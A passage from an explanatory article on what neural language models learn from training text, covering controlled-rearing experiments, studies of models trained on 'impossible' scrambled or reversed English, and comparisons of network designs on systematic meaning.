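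Cacioli's explanation is that parents repeat themselves, saying things like "that's a ball. see the ball? can you get the ball?" In the training text, the nouns from the test had a 36.4% chance, on average, of recurring within three sentences. Only 524 of the 893,989 sentences contained two or more of these nouns, and most of those were compounds such as "kitty cat". A model trained to predict such speech should therefore learn to assign a higher probability to a noun that has recently appeared.

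This explains the direction of the effect but not its size. Nouns that parents repeated more often didn't produce a stronger effect, though with only nine nouns a relationship would be easy to miss. A direct test would be to train the same network on the same speech with most of the repetitions removed.

Some models that learn from speech paired with pictures do develop mutual exclusivity. Cacioli suggests that a learner needs objects to attach names to, which text alone doesn't supply. This fits the objection that text leaves out much of what speakers refer to. But the evidence comes from comparing separate studies whose models also differed in design and training. Adding pictures also doesn't guarantee a strong bias, since a 2025 study that Cacioli cites found only a weak form of it in leading models trained on images and text.

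### Removing a construction from the text

Controlled rearing can also show whether a model must be trained on examples of a pattern to learn it. In 2024, Kanishka Misra and Kyle Mahowald studied phrases such as "a beautiful five days", which are rare and slightly odd, because "a" doesn't normally go with a plural. They trained transformers on about as many words as a child might hear, after removing sentences containing this construction. The models still preferred it to altered versions such as "a five beautiful days".

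They then removed related phrases such as "a few days", and the models learned the construction less well. The models had apparently learned it partly from more common patterns. In another experiment, the models learned the construction better when its training examples were more varied, and Moisio and colleagues later found a similar effect with new kinds of subject.

The same method could test scalar implicature. A researcher could remove every "some but not all" from the training text, along with any discussion of what "some" suggests, and see whether a model trained on the rest still predicts a mention of students who failed after "some students passed". If it does, the researcher could then also remove passages where a writer's choice between "some" and "all" reveals what happened.

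The training task can change what a network learns even when the text stays the same. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) describes an example from work on forming questions. To turn "the dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, English speakers move the second "is" to the front, because it belongs to the main clause. Recurrent networks trained only to convert statements into questions learned a rule based on word order instead. In later work, networks trained on the same data with a more realistic task learned the rule based on clauses.

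### Scrambled and backwards English

In 2023, Noam Chomsky and two colleagues wrote that programs like ChatGPT were "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible", meaning that they would learn languages no human could. Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024). They trained GPT-2 from scratch on English and on altered versions that reversed the words, shuffled them, or placed a marker a fixed distance after each verb. GPT-2 learned English more easily than any of the altered versions.

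They measured this with perplexity, which shows how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely tokens.

An ideal predictor would predict backwards English exactly as well as English. Suppose half of all sentences are "dogs bark", a quarter are "dogs run" and a quarter are "cats run". In forward order, "dogs" comes first with probability 3/4 and "bark" follows with probability 2/3, so the sentence "dogs bark" has probability 1/2. In reverse order, "bark" comes first with probability 1/2 and "dogs" is then certain, so the probability is again 1/2. The same holds for every sentence, and for any shuffle that follows a reversible rule. If GPT-2 does worse on such a language, the reason is that the network learns some patterns more easily than others.

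Random shuffling is different because it makes the text less predictable for any learner. Five different words can appear in 120 orders, so shuffling them can add as much as log<sub>2</sub> 120 ≈ 6.9 bits of uncertainty to a sentence, or about 1.4 bits per word.

*Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with larger models. The table shows how much higher each model's perplexity was on an altered language than on a matching version of English.

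| Change to English | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sentence reversed | 1.1% | −0.5% | – | – |
| Words after a random point reversed | 9.9% | 6.9% | 5.5% | 2.9% |
| Verb marker moved four words later | 32.9% | 13.2% | 2.2% | 1.2% |
| One fixed shuffle for each sentence length | 58.3% | 36.6% | 21.8% | 17.0% |
| Random shuffle | 83.9% | 91.8% | 33.6% | 39.3% |

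Complete reversal makes almost no difference, while a fixed shuffle makes a large one. This fits a bias that Futrell and Mahowald call information locality, a preference for text in which words that help predict each other are close together, because reversing a sentence keeps neighbouring words together and shuffling separates them. Backwards English also uses a consistent word order to mark who did what to whom, so a network could presumably learn thematic roles from it.

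Jia and colleagues conclude that larger models can master impossible languages because they rely more on meaning and less on grammar. But the comparison doesn't isolate size, because Llama and Qwen had already been trained on trillions of tokens. Within the Qwen family, where the amount of prior training was the same, the penalty for a fixed shuffle stayed at about 22% from 0.5 to 7 billion weights and fell to 17% only at 14 billion.

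Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, found no general preference for possible languages when they trained GPT-2 on nine languages and six altered versions of each. The real language was easier to learn in only 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what one would expect by chance. Russian was also harder than every altered version of several other languages, so difficulty of learning didn't separate possible languages from impossible ones.

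That count treats large and tiny differences alike. One alteration swapped only the first and third tokens of each sentence, which leaves most of a long sentence unchanged. Another was complete reversal, which would make no difference to an ideal predictor. For each of these, the real language was easier in only two of the nine languages, but it was easier in eight of nine when the researchers swapped neighbouring tokens throughout the sentence. Ziv and colleagues also divided text into tokens differently from Kallini's team and used other training settings, which they acknowledge could have changed the results.

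Jeffrey Bowers and Jeff Mitchell argue in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) that the languages that are hard for models to learn are simply more complex or random. This is clearly true of random shuffling. A fixed shuffle with a separate rule for every sentence length is also more complex than English word order. But a preference for simple rules is still a bias, and it could help a network learn one way of combining words instead of memorizing a list of sentences.

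Tim Hunter objected in 2025 that the study doesn't compare impossible languages with ones based on phrases. In the version with verb markers, for example, the control language puts the marker directly after the verb and the impossible one puts it several words later. Neither rule depends on phrases. GPT-2 may do better on the control only because short distances are easier than long ones.

It's also unclear how well people would learn impossible languages. Futrell and Mahowald, who worked with Kallini on the original study, cite a 2003 experiment in which people learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real one.

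### Different networks with the same text

The experiments with altered English mostly used GPT-2, so they can't show whether another design would give the same results. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) compared a small GPT-2 with LSTMs, which are recurrent networks. On a small set of simple sentences, GPT-2's prediction error was about twice as high for backwards sentences as for normal ones, but the LSTMs showed no such pattern. The large effect of reversal is surprising given the other results and may be specific to such a small, simple dataset.

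Brasoveanu and Dotlacil (2026) tested systematicity directly in a larger comparison, *The Learnability of Model-Theoretic Interpretation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks*. They trained 140 networks with seven designs to work out what sentences mean. Brasoveanu and Dotlačil (2025) explain the method in an earlier version that covered four of the designs. The sentences describe a tiny world with three people, three games, three toys and four locations. For each sentence, the network has to produce 150 numbers that represent the situations in which the sentence is true.

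The tests use combinations that the researchers left out of training. In one of the easier tests, a network has to understand "charlie beats heidi" without having seen that sentence, but it was trained on another description of the same result, such as "heidi loses to charlie". In the hardest test, it might have to understand a sentence about Charlie and a doll when no training sentence described that event.

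A network could do fairly well on "charlie beats heidi" by learning only that somebody wins and somebody loses. To rule this out, the researchers compare the event in the sentence with competing events, such as Heidi winning. Each event's score is the change in its probability given the network's output, divided by the largest possible change in that direction. The score is negative if the output lowers the probability.

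Suppose the probability that Charlie wins rises from 20% to 80%, and the probability that Heidi wins falls from 20% to 5%. Charlie's score is (0.8 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.75, and Heidi's is (0.05 − 0.2) / 0.2 = −0.75. Subtracting Heidi's score from Charlie's gives the network an advantage of 1.5. A network that raised both probabilities equally would get zero, because it would have learned nothing about who won.

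Networks with different designs but similar numbers of weights did about equally well on the easy tests. On the hardest one, two kinds of gated recurrent network, LSTMs and GRUs, significantly outperformed the transformers. A recurrent network updates a single running state with each word. Gates are numbers the network computes for each word to control how much of the old state to keep and how much to replace. A simple recurrent network, which has no gates, lacked this advantage, so Brasoveanu and Dotlacil conclude that gating is critical. Training the networks to represent people and objects as well as events also improved the scores of most designs.

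This is good evidence that design affects systematicity, since the sentences were the same for every network. It's weak evidence that LSTMs would make better chatbots, because the networks in the earlier version had only about 66,000 weights and the researchers trained them on the correct meaning of each sentence instead of on word prediction. LSTMs also failed badly on Lake and Baroni's SCAN commands, so a design can do better on one kind of new combination without being more systematic in general.

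### What "not built in" can mean

Every learner that goes beyond its training text needs some bias. In the language of four sentences, a network trained only on aRa and aRb has no basis for accepting or rejecting bRa unless it is already biased toward some rules over others. More varied text can rule out some of these rules, but it will always leave undetermined whether some sentences are acceptable. Emmanuel Chemla and Ryan Nefdt made a similar point in the title of a 2024 paper, *No such thing as a general learner*.

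So "not built in" can only mean that nobody gave the network explicit rules for these abilities. The network still has biases, but Futrell and Mahowald describe them as soft, meaning that they make some patterns easier to learn without making others impossible. For example, a network that tends to connect nearby items can still learn shuffled English, though less well. The biases also needn't be specific to language, since a tendency to connect nearby items may help with many kinds of data.

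Developers can also add a bias without writing any rules. *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way of preparing a network's starting weights to favour structures like those of human language, and compares how easily the network then learns ordinary and shuffled text. If such a network became systematic after training on less text, the prepared weights would be part of the reason, even though the network's design was ordinary.

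The percentage that comes from the text is also not fixed, because it depends on which texts and networks are compared. In Askari and colleagues' experiment, switching from RoBERTa to GPT-2 raised the overall score by 12 to 15 percentage points, while ten times more text raised it by 5 to 8. With a thousand times more text, or two networks that were more alike, the text might have mattered more.
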